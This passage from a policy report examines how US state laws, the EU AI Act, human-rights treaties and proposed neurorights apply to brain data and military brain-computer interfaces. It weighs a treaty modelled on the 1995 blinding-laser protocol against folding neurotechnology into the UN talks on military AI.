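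These laws mainly regulate companies. State legislatures generally cannot restrict what federal intelligence agencies do, and California's law lets companies comply with court orders and cooperate with law enforcement. A headband maker could therefore be barred from selling a customer's recordings to an advertiser but still have to give them to an investigator with a warrant.

The EU's AI Act is stricter about emotion recognition. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A Chinese-style cap that tracks factory workers' moods would be illegal in the EU. An airline could still use a fatigue monitor, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. Its introductory text gives fatigue detection in pilots and professional drivers as an example.

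The EU AI Act restricts police less than it restricts employers. It classes polygraphs and similar AI tools for law enforcement as high-risk, which requires measures such as testing, documentation and human oversight, but it does not ban them. Armed forces and intelligence services have even more freedom, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sold the same headset to an air force and a haulage firm would have to follow the Act only for its sales to the haulage firm.

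| Rule | Does it bind? | Does it exempt defence or national security? |
|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture | Yes, the states that joined | No |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Yes, the states that joined; China has not ratified | No for freedom of thought; security can justify some limits on privacy |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | No | Governments are free to disregard it in any field |
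| Human Rights Council guidelines, requested in 2025 | No | They would apply existing rights, with the limits those rights already have |
| Secretary-General's recommendations, 2026 | No | They concern justice systems, not military operations |
| Chile's constitution, 2021 | Yes, in Chile | The amendment contains no exemption |
| US state neural-data laws | Yes, mainly companies | Federal agencies are outside their reach |
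| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU | Yes, for systems used exclusively for those purposes |

### Would new "neurorights" help?

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights in 2017: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The last would protect a person's sense of identity from unwanted changes to the brain. The Neurorights Foundation's similar list adds fair access to mental enhancement and protection from biased algorithms. Supporters, whose best evidence is Chile's ruling, argue that the existing treaties predate any means of recording thoughts and that a named right would give courts and legislators something definite to enforce.

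Critics such as the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz reply that human rights already protect the mind, and that adding overlapping rights could weaken all of them. If a government creates a new right to mental privacy with exceptions for security, its lawyers may argue that the exceptions also apply to freedom of thought, which currently has none. The Human Rights Council's request for guidelines on existing law is closer to the critics' position.

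The critics are probably right about interrogation. The bans on coercion and ill-treatment are already binding, and the main problem is that police ignore them or obtain doubtful consent. A clear interpretation by courts or UN bodies would help more than a new right. Existing law is weaker on brain data that people voluntarily give to a company or that comes from devices they are ordered to wear, since privacy rights leave governments a lot of discretion. A new right would not solve this by itself, because legislators would still have to decide whether an intelligence agency can buy recordings and whether a commander can use them in a promotion decision.

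### A treaty, or a place in the talks on military AI

Few of the lawyers who have studied a complete ban on military BCIs support it. Gielas considers it disproportionate because it could delay treatments for patients. She points instead to a 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before armies had widely deployed such weapons. It banned only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness as a combat function, not all military lasers. A similar agreement on BCIs could ban high-risk types, such as implants, or forbid any BCI from directly controlling a weapon.

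The laser protocol worked partly because it named a specific injury. A ban on implants would be a poor equivalent, because the same device could help a paralysed veteran or steer a drone. A ban on devices designed to injure the brain would be closer to the protocol, as would a ban on weapons that fire on a signal the soldier is not aware of. Armies would give up little by accepting the second ban, since none has announced such a weapon. Inspectors would find either ban hard to check, because the difference between a permitted and a forbidden BCI may lie entirely in the software.

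Gielas also suggests steps that governments could take alone, such as funding only military BCIs that pass rigorous trials, or having patent offices warn regulators about dangerous inventions. The funding rule is more promising, because defence ministries already test weapons before buying them, whereas patent examiners lack the expertise in security and ethics they would need.

According to Small Wars Journal, UNIDIR's conference report recommends including neurotechnology in existing talks on arms control and AI, and requiring legal and ethical review early in research. Mantellassi and Madziwa give a reason to discuss neurotechnology and AI together: military BCIs depend on AI decoders, so they share AI's problems with biased training data and unclear human control. A separate forum on neurotechnology would have to repeat much of the discussion of these problems.

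The existing talks have moved slowly, however. A UN expert group spent about a decade on autonomous weapons, and its final report did little more than restate existing law, according to the Lieber Institute's page. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote that governments would meet in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Such talks require consensus, so one state can block an agreement.

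Adding a long list of neurotechnology questions could make agreement even harder. A short rule requiring a person to consciously approve each attack, with time to cancel it, would cover the reactive BCI without mentioning brains. But governments that want fully autonomous weapons would oppose that rule for reasons unrelated to neurotechnology.
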